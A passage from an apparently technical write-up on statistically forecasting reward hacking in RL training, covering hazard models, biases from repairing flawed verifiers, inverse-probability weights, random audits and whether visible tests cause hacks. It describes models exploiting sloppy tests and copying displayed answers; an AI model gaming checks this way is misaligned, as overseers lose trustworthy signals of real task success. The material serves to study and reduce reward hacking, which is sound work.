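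Suppose 100 problems have the same recorded features. While reading rollouts, the engineers notice that 20 of them have sloppy tests, an unrecorded feature. Those 20 have a hazard of 30% at the next visit and the other 80 have a hazard of 5%, so the average is 10%. The engineers repair 15 of the sloppy ones before that visit. The remaining 85 should then produce 5 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.05 = 5.5 hacks on average, a hazard of 6.5%. If the next run has new problems with the original mixture, a forecast of 6.5% will be about a third too low.

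Repairs distort the hazard model's estimates less if engineers choose what to repair using only features already in the model. The estimates can then stay correct on average, although they become less precise because the data contain fewer high-risk problems. Engineers should therefore record why they chose each repair, including anything they noticed in the rollouts.

With that record, they can use inverse-probability weights, the same remedy as for withdrawn problems in the Brier score. In the example, a problem with sloppy tests had a 5 in 20 chance of remaining unrepaired, so each of the remaining five gets a weight of 4. The weighted hazard is

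$$\frac{4\times5\times0.30+80\times0.05}{4\times5+80}=10\%,$$

which is the correct average. If the engineers had repaired all 20, there would have been nothing left to weight, and no calculation could have recovered the risk.

Leaving a random one in five of the dangerous problems unrepaired would guarantee that four of the 20 stay in the data, each with a weight of 5. But there's a 24% chance that the model would hack none of the four at the next visit, and the estimate would then drop to about 4%. It would be 9% with one hack and 14% with two. The engineers would also be knowingly training the model on flawed problems, which is hard to defend if a hack could do serious harm.

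A safer option, so far untested, is to train on the repaired verifier's reward while running the old verifier in the background. A rollout that exploits the old flaw would count as a hack in the data but earn no reward. This should give nearly the same first-hack time, since training can't reinforce a hack on a problem before the first one occurs. The method works only if the repair leaves the prompt and files unchanged. It would also miss some of the spread of hacking from one problem to others, because training no longer reinforces these hacks.

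Engineers should also spend some of their audit time on problems chosen at random, including those with low forecasts. Otherwise, they will find flaws mainly in problems with high forecasts, and the forecasts will seem more accurate than they are. Random audits are inefficient when flaws are rare. If engineers audit 50 random problems from a pool of 1,000 and find no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the share with a flaw is still 5.8%, or nearly 60 problems.

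A repaired problem should return to the data as a new version. The old record ends at the repair, and the new one begins at the next visit, with columns for the version number and the type of repair. Combining the two records would attribute to the new verifier visits it never scored, or hacks it would have rejected. The versions still aren't independent, because they share a prompt and the policy may have learned from the old one to look for shortcuts. Repaired problems also started out riskier than average, so comparing them with problems that never needed a repair would make repairs look less effective than they are.

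### Predictors that aren't causes

A feature of a training problem can predict hacks without being worth changing. Suppose the model hacks problems with long prompts twice as often as those with short ones, only because harder tasks tend to need longer descriptions. Prompt length would then improve the forecast, but shortening the prompts wouldn't make the problems less likely to be hacked. Even a feature that causes hacking may be the wrong one to change. If the model hacks hard problems because its honest attempts fail, replacing them with easy ones would reduce hacking, but it would also remove the training the engineers wanted.

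It is less clear how much hiding visible tests would help. In the ten invented problems, the hacking rate was about ten times higher when the prompt displayed the tests. Hiding them might remove most of that risk, since the model could no longer copy the answers. But if those problems also came from an older collection with weaker verifiers, the model might find another way to pass.

The engineer can test whether showing the tests leads to earlier hacks by hiding them in a random half of the problems that display them and comparing the first-hack times. If problems with the same verifier affect one another, it's better to randomly assign whole verifiers instead of single problems, and to repeat the comparison over several seeds. A smaller difference than the coefficient predicted would mean that visible tests were partly a marker for something else. They could still help the engineer decide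 which environments to inspect, but the engineer would have to read the verifier and the rollouts to find the flaw to fix.
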